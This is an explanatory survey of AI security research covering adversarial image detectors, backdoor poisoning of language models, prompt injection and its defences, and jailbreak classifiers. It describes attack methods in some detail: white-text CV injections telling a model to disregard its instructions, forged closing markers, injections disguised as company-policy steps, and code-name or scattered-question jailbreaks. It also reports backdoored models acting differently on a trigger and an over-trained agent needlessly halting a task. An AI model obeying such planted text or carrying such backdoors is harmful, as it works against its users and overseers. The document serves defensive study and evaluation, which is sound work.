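This works because the search always finds an image that the detector accepts and labels correctly. The altered image x̂ is at most ε/2 from the original image x, so x is within the search's range, and the detector accepts x. The search may find a different image, x′, but x′ is also at most ε/2 from x̂, so it is at most ε from x. The detector gives the right label to every image it accepts within that distance of x.

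A similar argument applies to codes that correct errors in messages. Suppose the only valid messages are 000 and 111. If one or two digits change, the result is invalid, so the receiver can detect up to two errors. But it can correct only one by choosing the nearer valid message, because if two digits of 000 change, the result is nearer to 111. In general, a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

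The classifier in the proof is far too slow to use. A small colour photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. Even if each could only stay the same or move one step up or down, the classifier would have to search 3³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 1,400 digits. But it needs no training data beyond what the detector used. Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, so a claim about a very robust detector should be as surprising as the matching claim about a classifier.

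He applied this test to 14 published detectors and found that 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. For example, Miller and colleagues claimed 75% accuracy at a distance of 2.9 for their 2019 detector. This implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached only 30%. These detectors are much more likely to have been weaker than claimed than to reflect unnoticed breakthroughs in classification, because most had been tested only on fixed attacks. In one paper that did try adaptive attacks, the permitted change was larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could have replaced one digit with another.

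The theorem does not prove that any of the 12 claims is false, or that robust detection is impossible. People easily recognise slightly altered images, so some kind of robust classifier must exist. A detector may also tolerate changes up to twice as large as a classifier can. Among defences with mathematically guaranteed accuracy, the best classifier reached 39% for changes of one size and a detector reached 37% for changes twice as large, almost exactly what one would expect from the theorem.

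The proof also depends on a measure of distance in which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The usual measure for a sticker on a road sign, the area it covers, lacks this property. Tramèr's comparison figures date from 2021 and 2022, and robust classifiers have improved since, so some of the gaps would now be smaller. The theorem does not depend on those figures, so researchers can still use it to check a detector published in 2026.

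Evtimov and colleagues question how much small changes to pixels matter in practice. Most attackers they considered realistic could not edit the pixels a system receives, but did not need to keep their changes invisible either. Someone who projects a stop sign onto a road does not care whether people can see it. Real attackers may therefore have less access than the theorem assumes but many more kinds of input to choose from.

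### Poisoning the training data

In a poisoning attack, someone adds or alters training examples so that the model learns something the attacker wants. This often creates a backdoor, meaning that the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Ordinary tests rarely include the trigger, so they usually miss the backdoor.

Developers can try to remove poisoned examples before training. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common method called spectral signatures. It converts each training example into a model's internal features, looks for a direction in which some examples stand apart from the rest, and removes those furthest along it. This can work well if the poisoned examples share an odd feature, such as a strange word, but the filter has little to detect if they look ordinary.

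Coordinated poisoned data is hard to remove because an attacker can choose values that pass the filter and all shift the average in the same direction. Suppose 1,000 records have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the filter rejects anything more than three standard deviations from the average, which means below 20 or above 80. It will catch an accidental 500. Mistakes too small for it to catch will fall on both sides of the average and partly cancel out. But if an attacker adds 100 records with a value of 79, all of them pass, and they raise the average to 52.6 and the standard deviation to 12.7. If the filter recalculates its limits from this data, the upper limit rises from 80 to about 91, so the attacker can then add even higher values.

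Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage, which would be impractical for large models. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data, designed to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase.

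The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.00016% of the roughly 260 billion tokens used to train the largest models, and 0.0035% of the smaller amount used to train the smallest. The larger models' extra clean data did not weaken the attack, perhaps because larger models learn from fewer examples.

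Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. They trained one model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the clean data contained 1,000 examples or 100,000.

The gibberish backdoor was deliberately simple, and today's leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training, when developers teach a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. The researchers also placed the poisoned documents directly in the training set, so the study doesn't show how many would have got past a developer's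 filters.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measures whether text that outsiders have added to web pages survives page collection, text extraction and quality filtering. Wikipedia, a target in earlier research, supplies only 0.067% of the documents in one modern training set, so an attacker who can use ordinary web pages has far more places to put text.

Even an imperfect filter makes poisoning harder. If a filter removes 99% of the poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 in the training set has to publish 25,000. False positives also matter less here than in a hospital, because nobody has to review the rejected documents, and a developer with billions of documents can spare some good ones. But this calculation holds only if the attacker keeps writing the same kind of document. An attacker who can test documents against a similar filter will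 publish only the ones that pass.

More complicated backdoors may require more poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) describes backdoors that make an AI agent take a harmful action. The poison made up 0.1% of the training tokens, which would be 260 million tokens in a set of 260 billion, about 600 times as many as in the gibberish attack. With the share held constant, the attack became more effective as models grew. The poisoned documents could state the link between the trigger and the action as a fact, without showing an agent carrying it out, so a filter for examples of bad behaviour might miss them. According to the paper, developers cannot assume post-training will remove such a backdoor. It recommends trusted data sources but describes monitoring the finished agent's behaviour as more practical.

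### When the poisoned data looks normal

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts defences against poisoning by when they act. Before training, developers can remove suspicious examples. During training, they can reduce the influence of examples that seem unreliable. After training, they can look for signs of a backdoor in the model or its inputs. One such method makes large random changes to an input and checks whether the model's answer stays the same, since a trigger may keep forcing the same answer when a normal one should usually change.

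Developers can also have a language model reword each training example before fine-tuning, which can remove a trigger phrase even if no one has found it. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) reports that this protects models from backdoors and from poison that uses no trigger.

Rewriting was less effective in another test. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) studied poison that contains no strange words or harmful content. The researchers had a language model with a hidden preference for a person, country or religion write short answers to ordinary questions, then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the target. One remaining answer converts 15 degrees Celsius to 59 degrees Fahrenheit. Models trained on the remaining answers still tended to name the target when asked about their favourite leader, country or religion.

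The table shows how often one such model, GPT-4.1 Mini, named the target when different defences were applied. Models trained on clean data almost never named it. Removing a random tenth of the examples serves as the comparison, because it should have almost no effect.

| Target | Random tenth removed | Spectral signatures | AI judge that knew the attack | Every answer reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
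| Catholicism | 66% | 72% | 46% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 65% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Spectral signatures did not help. The AI judge helped only a little, even when given the target and exact details of how the attack worked. Rewording lowered the average from about 60% to 33% for this model, so Draganov and colleagues seem too harsh in describing its effect as marginal. But rewording did not stop the attack for any target, and for the United Kingdom the figure was higher than without it. In all, the attack survived 11 defences that work on the data. A classifier trained on examples of the poison stopped the attack for only one of the four targets.

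The judge and a filter for unusual words each caught every poisoned example in a cruder attack that relied on an odd trigger word. In the new attack, neither flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, roughly the rate at which they flagged clean ones. A developer who had tested them only on the cruder attack would have thought both were excellent.

In most of the tests, every example in the dataset was poisoned, which greatly limits the attack in practice. It also helps explain why outlier removal failed, because there was no clean majority for the poison to stand out from. Unlike in the study by Souly and colleagues, success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. Someone who can slip a few pages into a huge web collection probably couldn't carry out this attack, but a company that supplies a whole fine-tuning dataset could. A developer can reduce the risk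 by checking where a dataset came from and by combining data from several independent suppliers, much as a grid operator benefits from having meters that one attacker can't control all at once.

Tests after training caught some of what the filters missed. When Draganov and colleagues asked the models directly about their preferences, an AI judge found something odd in every test of the ordinary poisoned models, but also in 30% of the tests of clean models. The judge did much worse when the preference appeared only in response to a trigger.

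### Making attacks more expensive

Evtimov and colleagues recommend judging a defence by how much work it creates for an attacker compared with the effort of running it. Their own attacks seldom worked the first time, even with full access, so a system can hinder attackers by refusing further inputs after several suspicious ones.

Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success and every failure raises an alarm. With 200 attempts, an attacker is 98% likely to succeed at least once. If the system locks the account after five failures, the chance falls to about 10%. The attacker can open more accounts, but that takes time and money, especially if each one requires a phone number or a payment card. The limit also affects honest users who make several mistakes in a row, so they need a way to get back in.

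Requiring inputs that are harder to fake has a similar effect. An attacker who can upload an image file can edit every pixel, but one who has to go through the system's own camera needs a physical object or a projector. Evtimov and colleagues found that objects designed to fool a vision system often worked in some frames of a video but not in others. A system can therefore compare its answers across frames and treat sudden changes as a possible sign of an attack. It can also compare readings from different types of sensor, such as a camera and a depth sensor, so that an attacker has to fool both at once.

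Attackers will adapt to these measures too, so defenders must be able to change them quickly. Replacing a model can take a long time because other programs depend on its outputs. Evtimov and colleagues therefore prefer to put checks around the model, where engineers can update them as soon as they learn of a new attack.

Limiting the number of attempts protects a system much less if attackers have their own copy of the model and its checks. They can make thousands of attempts in private and send the real system only an input that already works.

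## Can text be checked before a language model reads it?

A program can easily check a text's length, file type and hidden characters before a language model reads it. It is much harder to check whether the text will make the model do something its user never asked for, since almost any sentence might. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means putting instructions in material the model reads. Existing defences stop most known attacks, but attackers who adapt to a defence usually get past it.

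### The comparison with SQL injection

SQL injection is possible when a program builds a database command by joining its own text to text a visitor has typed. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text separately. The program first sends a command with a gap in it, such as "find the customer whose surname is ___", and the database works out what the command will do. Because the command is then fixed, the database can only compare the visitor's text with stored surnames. "O'Reilly" works normally despite its apostrophe, and text containing SQL commands is treated as a surname that matches no customer.

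A language model has no such gap. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents as one sequence of tokens, and predicts what comes next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that prompt injection may therefore never be fully fixed.

In one example, a recruiter asks a model to score whether each CV meets the requirements for a job. One candidate adds hidden text that tells the model to disregard its instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the text is white on a white page, the recruiter sees an ordinary CV, but the model reads the extra sentence. Security specialists call this an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never uses the system directly. Developers can train a model to give the recruiter's request more weight than the candidate's,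 but this only makes the model more likely to follow the recruiter, whereas a parameterised query guarantees that a database won't treat input as a command.

David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. For example, a job candidate who cannot approve a CV might trick the model into approving it. David C recommends designing systems on the assumption that some injections will succeed, and limiting what the model can do. Attackers knew about SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. He worries that companies are now adding language models to most of their software in much the same way.

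### What ordinary checks still do

The strongest ordinary check is to avoid free text where a system doesn't need it. An attacker can't write an instruction in a field that accepts only a date or one of five job titles. Where free text is necessary, limits on length and file type restrict what an attacker can submit. For example, a recruiter might accept only PDFs of up to three pages.

Programs should also convert text to a standard form. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, often has several ways to write what looks like the same text. For example, it has a second, wider set of Latin letters for use alongside Chinese and Japanese. A filter that searches for a word will miss it in wide letters, though a language model may still read it. A conversion called NFKC turns these variants into ordinary letters. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection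 is Regime-Dependent*, apply NFKC to every prompt before running their detectors. It doesn't convert the Cyrillic "а", which looks exactly like the Latin letter. It also changes "x²" to "x2", which could change the meaning of a maths question.

Some Unicode characters are invisible, and one set of them can spell out whole sentences that most programs don't display but some models can read. Deleting all invisible characters would remove the hidden sentences, but Persian uses one to control how letters join, and some emoji split into separate emoji without one. A program that handles many languages therefore needs a list of the invisible characters to keep.

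Similar care is needed with reserved tokens, which software uses to mark the structure of a prompt, such as the point where the user's message begins. If a document contains the text of such a marker and the software converts it into the real token, the rest of the document will appear to come from the user or the developer. The software should treat those characters as ordinary text, much as a database program treats the apostrophe in "O'Reilly" as part of the name. This stops forged markers but has no effect on a sentence that merely claims to come from the developer.

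### When the checker and the model read different versions

A check protects a model only if it covers the same text the model reads. A recruiter who looks through a printed CV will miss white letters that a program extracts from the file. Similarly, a text filter finds no words in a CV that is a scanned picture, though a model that accepts images can read them.

Detectors can also miss injections in long texts. Liu (2026) reports in *Passing the Test You Trained On* that many detectors read only 512 to 2,048 tokens at a time. Suppose a program gives a detector only the first 512 tokens of a 3,000-token report but gives the model the whole report. An attacker can then avoid detection by putting the injection on the last page. Splitting the report into six parts and checking each one solves this problem but causes more false alarms. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of parts, and its errors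 are independent, it will wrongly flag about 6% of reports.

Programs often shrink large images before passing them to a model, and an attacker can design an image whose hidden text becomes readable only at the smaller size. A detector that examines the original will miss it. Changes to line breaks can also hide an attack from a text search. One test environment for agents changes the line breaks when it prepares a tool's output, so Liu could not find planted attacks by searching for their exact wording, and a phrase filter would have the same problem.

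An agent may read a web page as HTML code, a simplified version called Markdown, the outline that browsers prepare for blind users, or a screenshot. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, made all four versions of thousands of pages and confirmed that each attack was present in all four versions of its page. Detection still depended on the version. Of the attacks that the model GPT-OSS 20B found, it noticed 18% in only one of the three text versions. It caught 74% of attacks in the version where it did best, and 88% if an alarm in any version counted. GPT-5.4 nano's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 78% on the outline to 38% on screenshots.

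Developers should therefore convert the material first, check the result, and give the model exactly what the detector checked. They should also test the detector on the converted text, because its score on another version may be misleading.

### Lists of forbidden phrases

The simplest way to look for an attack is to search for phrases that attackers often use, such as ones telling a model to disregard its instructions. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested the phrase patterns in his own open-source tool on 8,276 attack prompts that he had not used to design the tool. The patterns caught about 92% of the attacks that openly tried to override a model's instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler ones hidden in other material. An attack written as a polite note about a new company procedure, for example, may contain no suspicious words.

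David C warns against relying on such lists because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. The lists also block innocent text, such as a security newsletter that quotes an attack to explain it.

More elaborate rules combine several clues. Akinrele and Gowda add points to a prompt's score for features such as imitating a system message or requesting encoded output, and extra points if suspicious features occur together. They subtract points for harmless contexts, such as homework, when there is no stronger evidence of an attack. The score improved detection only a little, and only on some kinds of data. But an operator can see which rules raised the alarm, which helps in deciding whether to believe it, whereas most other detectors give only a score.

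Rules can also allow for rewording. One of Munirathinam's detectors compares a text with known attacks much as biologists compare strands of DNA, and counts certain synonyms as matches. It caught 19 of 20 attacks, but it caught none when an attacker who knew its list of synonyms reworded the attacks.

### Marking untrusted text

Developers can try to show the model which text is data. A Microsoft technique called spotlighting puts markers around untrusted text or alters it, for example by inserting an unusual character between words. The prompt tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked or altered text. Another technique, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so the model is less likely to lose track of it.

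Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much the details of marking matter in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*. Three language models sorted news articles into four topics, and the attacker added a note to each article claiming that a wrong topic was verified and certain. Without a defence, the note succeeded on essentially every article with all three models. With a brief warning that the article was untrusted, it still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

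Combining markers around the article with explicit rules worked much better. This cut the attack's success rate to 2% on two of the models, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash, but only to 33% on OpenAI's gpt-6-luna. The rules for the first two models were in the system message, the part of the prompt reserved for the developer, while the rules for gpt-6-luna came after the question. The researchers then moved the rules, and also tried a version of the attack with a forged closing marker, which makes the note appear to be outside the article.

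| Position of the rules (gpt-6-luna) | Note alone | Note after a forged closing marker |
|---|---|---|
| After the question | 33% | 89% |
| In the system message | 3% | 4% |
| In a system message that also describes the task | 1% | 3% |

With the rules in the weaker position, forging the marker nearly tripled the attack's success rate. A program can prevent this by choosing a new random marker for each request. The system-message results are encouraging, but Yao and colleagues wrote only three texts to defeat the markers, and an automated search might find better ones.

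### Training models to ignore instructions in data

A developer can also train the model itself to resist planted instructions. In StruQ, a method from 2024, the software separates instructions from data in the prompt with reserved markers and removes any copies of those markers from the data. Developers then fine-tune the model on examples in which the data contains a planted instruction and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign, a later method, pairs each such example with two answers, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the planted instruction, and trains the model to raise the probability of the first relative to the second.

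This training can make a model too cautious, because agents often need to follow instructions they find in data. For example, to change a user's password, an agent may have to follow a website's instruction to enter a code from an email. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an ordinary model found the code and finished the job. After defensive training, the model stopped and asked the user for the code, although the user had told it to finish without help. The training had given it many reasons to distrust tool output and few to act on it. A perfect barrier between instructions and data, like the one in a parameterised query, would cause the same problem.

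RAISED tries to avoid this by training the model to behave as if the injection were not there. The researchers keep a frozen copy of the original model and record the probabilities it assigns to each next token when the data is clean. They then train a second copy to produce the same probabilities when the data contains an injection. The training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

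D(q ‖ p) = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

where qᵢ is the original model's probability for token i and pᵢ is the new model's. Suppose that after reading a clean email the original model has a 95% chance of starting a reply and a 5% chance of forwarding a file. If an injection changes the new model's chances to 40% and 60%, the divergence is about 0.70, and training pushes it back towards zero. Some of the training examples contain genuine instructions that the model needs to follow. Because these appear in both the clean and the injected versions, the model learns to keep following them.

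With Google's Gemma-4-12B, RAISED cut the attack success rate on a standard agent test from 39.5% to 1.0%. When there was no attack, the model's task completion rate fell by only 1 percentage point, compared with 7 points for an equally resistant recent version of SecAlign. But Dhouib and colleagues tested RAISED only against attacks written in advance, without reference to the defended model.

### Separate detectors

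A detector for prompt injection is usually a small language model trained to label text as safe or suspect. It reads each document, web page or tool output before the main model does. If its score passes a threshold, the program discards the text or stops the task and refers it to a person. Detectors are popular because developers can add one without changing the main model.

Most detectors check only the text, so they cannot determine whether an instruction fits what the user wants. "Delete the old file" may be an attack in a restaurant review and a normal step in a software manual. Some systems therefore use a general language model as the judge and give it the user's request along with the text. Others test how the text affects a model. Data Sentinel instructs a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text that follows. If the model doesn't repeat the word, it has probably followed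 instructions in the text instead.

MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool output. If the agent tries to send the same email both times, the instruction to send it must have come from the tool output, because the second request did not call for an email.

### Attacks designed for each defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to each defence. Ten were defences against prompt injection, and two were against users who ask for forbidden help. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but their tests usually used a fixed collection of old attacks or a general-purpose attack program.

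In some tests the attackers had access to the model's full internals, in others they saw its scores, and in others only its answers. They always had large amounts of computing power. Most of the automated attacks worked as a loop. A language model proposed a batch of attacks, the researchers ran them against the defended system and scored the results, and the language model used the scores to write a better batch. When the target was a detector, the attacker saw both its confidence score and whether it had raised an alarm. More than 500 people also tried to break the defences in an online competition.

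| Defence | Type | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marking | above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | repeating the request | above 95% |
| StruQ | training | every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor | detectors | above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | detector | 71% |
| MELON | comparing two runs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

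The tests differed, so these figures can't be used to rank the defences. The contrast with old, fixed attacks is clearer, since those succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign. Data Sentinel is missing from the table because its test measured whether an attacker could make a model do a different task. The attacks got past it in every case.

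Many successful attacks looked like ordinary office messages. One presented the harmful action as a step that company policy required before the user's task could go ahead. Repeating the user's request didn't help because the model treated the harmful action as part of that request. Detectors struggled because any detector strict enough to flag such a message would also flag many genuine ones. The attacks on StruQ mostly imitated the developer's instructions in plain words, which a filter for reserved tokens can't stop.

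Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker generous conditions because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard that would be. Few websites would show an attacker a detector's confidence score, but anyone can download several of these detectors and practise in private. The attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time without using any knowledge of the defence. On a selected set of tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human attackers between them succeeded in all.

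Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks either. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors a useful but limited part of a defence, because they are easy to add and block some simple attacks.

### Detectors on unfamiliar text

An organisation that wants to block unsophisticated attacks still has to choose a detector, and published scores are a poor guide. Liu tested 15 detectors on material similar to what agents read in practice. He used two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, which supply the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. He ran those calls without a language model to collect tool outputs that were certain to be harmless. He then planted known attacks in the data, ran the same calls again, and labelled every output that had changed as injected. He also used BIPIA, an older benchmark of emails, tables and code.

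The first three columns of figures show recall when each detector's threshold allows 1% false positives. The last column shows the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks that the detector would have stopped at its normal threshold.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench | Harmless tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95% | 2% | 53% | 60% |
| Protect AI v2 | under 1% | under 1% | 10% | 69% |
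| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 10% | 69% | 58% | 2% |
| Prismor | 4% | 72% | 15% | 18% |
| Wolf Defender | 4% | 74% | 91% | 3% |
| Horizon-Labs | 38% | 82% | 100% | 0% |

PIGuard was by far the best detector on BIPIA and nearly useless on AgentDojo. It flagged harmless outputs, such as a message confirming a changed password. Its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which were almost identical to the test material. The training data also included most of the attacks used in τ-bench, but only as short separate prompts. When attacks appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52% of those it had been trained on and 56% of those that were new to it. Training on text in the same form improved detection, while training on the attack itself made no difference. Horizon-Labs, which did best on both agent benchmarks, was trained on agent-style inputs that came from none of the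 three benchmarks.

False-positive rates were more consistent. Detectors that raised many false alarms on AgentDojo tended to raise many on τ-bench. A team can therefore learn a good deal about a detector by running it on its own agent's normal work before planting any attacks.

Even a 1% false-positive rate adds up over a long task. The AgentDojo tasks had about 3.5 tool outputs each, so a detector with that rate and independent errors would wrongly stop about 3% of the tasks. An agent that reads 50 outputs would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm.

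Akinrele and Gowda found a similar pattern with prompts instead of tool outputs. They trained several detectors on 694 prompts and tested them on new prompts from the same sources and on prompts from other collections. They also tested LLM Guard, an existing product that uses the Protect AI v2 detector. The table shows recall at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Detector | Same sources as the training data | Attacks mixed with harmless prompts that sound like attacks | Another injection benchmark |
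|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts only | 62% | 54% | 15% |
| DeBERTa, a small language model | 94% | 60% | 29% |
| RoBERTa, another small model, plus the rule-based score | 96% | 43% | 32% |
| LLM Guard | 27% | 0.3% | 33% |

The two small language models caught nearly all the attacks in familiar data but less than a third of those in the last column. DeBERTa's 60% is an average over three training runs with very different results, so a team that trained it once could have got a much better or much worse detector. LLM Guard had the highest recall on one collection but caught almost no attacks in another. Both this study and Liu's used attacks that were fixed in advance, so they probably overstate how well the detectors would do against someone trying to evade them.

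### Using the model's own confidence

A model that has followed an injection might assign lower confidence to its answer, so a program could send low-confidence answers to a person. This looked promising at first in the news-sorting test by Yao and colleagues, where the wrong answers usually had lower confidence than normal ones (AUROC of 92% to 93%) when the attacker's note named a wrong topic without calling it certain.

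Although the ranking was good, the alarm missed between 36% and 73% of successful attacks, depending on the model and the articles used to set the threshold. The models' confidence was close to 100% for most clean articles, so an alarm that could go off for only 5% of them had to be set at a fairly low confidence level. In the paper's example, the model had 73% confidence in the attacker's topic, which was just enough to pass.

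When the attacker added the sentence calling the label certain, the models became confident in the wrong answer, and the alarm missed 95% to 100% of successful attacks. An attacker can write that sentence without access to the model or knowledge of the threshold. Asking a second language model didn't help, because it nearly always gave the same wrong answer. A different kind of model, built only to choose between options, gave the same wrong answer only 10% to 12% of the time. Comparing answers with that model caught most of the attacks on two of the three language models. On the third, the two models gave different answers on too many clean articles for the check to stay within its limit on false alarms.

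### Attacks on real websites

Prompt injection is already common enough to collect in large numbers. Chen and colleagues took pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026, and used a detector and a set of phrase patterns to flag about 1.1 million different pages as possible attacks. Three language models then judged each page twice, and the researchers kept the 58,036 pages that were judged to contain an injection at least four times out of six. After further checks, they included 32,187 real injections in the benchmark.

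The detector alone had flagged about 603,000 pages. Even if these included all 58,036 confirmed pages, only about one in ten of its alarms was correct, which is the base-rate problem again. The collection probably also contains too few subtle attacks, because it included only pages that the detector or the phrase patterns flagged.

Most of these real attacks were weak. When the researchers copied them unchanged into 1,024 test tasks, the attacks succeeded 0.5% to 4% of the time, depending on the agent. The researchers then had an automated attacker revise each injection after every failed attempt, based on the agent's response, for up to 64 attempts.

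| Agent | Original injection | After revision | After revision, where the goal was to change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 31% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 79% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 93% | 84% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95% | 91% |

The last column covers goals such as altering a file or sending a message. The two most resistant agents were much better at refusing these than at keeping false statements out of their answers. Someone who relies on an agent to compare products should therefore worry about biased answers as well as stolen data.

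Models also often recognised attacks that they failed to resist. In a separate test with 15 models, 74% of the injections that a model followed were ones the same model flagged when asked to look for attacks. A separate check can therefore catch attacks that succeed during a task. But strong general models raise many false alarms when used for this check. GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of harmless pages, and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 4% to 5% but missed more attacks.

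Chen and colleagues trained a much smaller detector on their own pages, and it did better, with a false-positive rate of 1.4% on HTML. It cost about 18 cents per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $19 for the leading models. The training pages came in pairs that were identical except for the injection, so the detector couldn't learn to recognise attacks by topic or layout. The test pages came from the same collection, so it may do worse on other pages, as PIGuard did.

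### What developers report

Major developers now publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model. In September 2026, Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model on an outside benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives figures from August 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attacked the model with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find prompt-injection weaknesses. Direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions, succeeded about 0.05% of the time. Injections in emails, web pages and other material succeeded 3.77% of the time. Direct attacks are probably easier to resist because the user's text is identified to the model as the user's, while an injection sits in material that the model has been told to use.

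An attack's success also depends on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Over 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with the safeguards on. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 98% of the time. The model therefore seems to resist some attacks however often the attacker tries, but the single-attempt rate still greatly understates a persistent attacker's chance of success.

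Repeated attempts may also reveal an attacker. David C advises companies to log the model's inputs and outputs and to investigate failed tool calls, since these may come from an attacker who is still refining an injection. A burst of failed calls can be an earlier and clearer warning than any detector's score, unless the attacker refined the injection on a private copy of the system.

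## How well do input screens stop people from misusing a model?

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes a request to make a model give help that its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. A screen for prompt injection, where the user is the victim, can look for instructions that don't fit the user's task. With a jailbreak, the harmful task is the user's task, so the screen has to assess whether the help itself would be dangerous.

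Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and some also run separate classifiers on requests and answers. Anthropic has published detailed tests of its classifiers, which now block very few ordinary requests and make jailbreaks much harder to find. However, skilled attackers have broken most versions, and Anthropic considers the current ones too weak for its next models.

### Building a screen from a written policy

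Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic builds such a screen:

1. Staff write a policy, called a constitution, that lists what the model may and may not help with. For example, it may explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals.
2. A language model that has no training in refusal writes example requests and answers for every category on both lists.
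3. Software translates and rewords the examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks.
4. Developers train the classifiers on all of this, together with harmless requests collected from contractors.
5. They choose the thresholds that catch the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives under fixed limits. One limit allowed at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on a public collection of real conversations.

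The list of permitted topics is essential because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry might learn to block all chemistry. The written policy also makes the screen quick to update, since staff can add a category for a new danger and generate examples of it without waiting to collect real attacks.

### Why developers also screen the answers

An input classifier checks the request before the model answers. An output classifier scores the answer after every token and stops it once the score passes a threshold, so the user doesn't have to wait for the whole answer to be checked. The user keeps whatever has already appeared on the screen. In one of Anthropic's tests, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer, and for a while a tester appeared to have evaded the classifier.

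Each layer of defence catches some attacks that the others miss. On a sample of prompts from human testers, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against a model that relied on its training alone, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with a second classifier as well.

But checking the request and the answer separately leaves a gap. A user can tell the model to use harmless-sounding code names, so that the answer looks innocent to anyone who hasn't read the request. Or the user can scatter pieces of a forbidden question through a long document and have the model put them together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, closed much of this gap with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request.

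A model gives worse answers when it has to work through such disguises, which makes it less useful to the attacker. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, but only 49% with one disguise and 32% with another. The wide difference between the two suggests that attackers could find other disguises that worsen the answers less.

### Tests of the first version

Anthropic's main concern is universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't tell which answers are wrong. In Anthropic's tests of its first prototype, the most successful tester got detailed answers to 60% of questions under the stricter standard. At that rate, if the steps are independent, an attacker's chance of getting detailed answers for every step of a ten-step process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The real chance of completing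 the process would be higher, because partial answers and textbooks also help.

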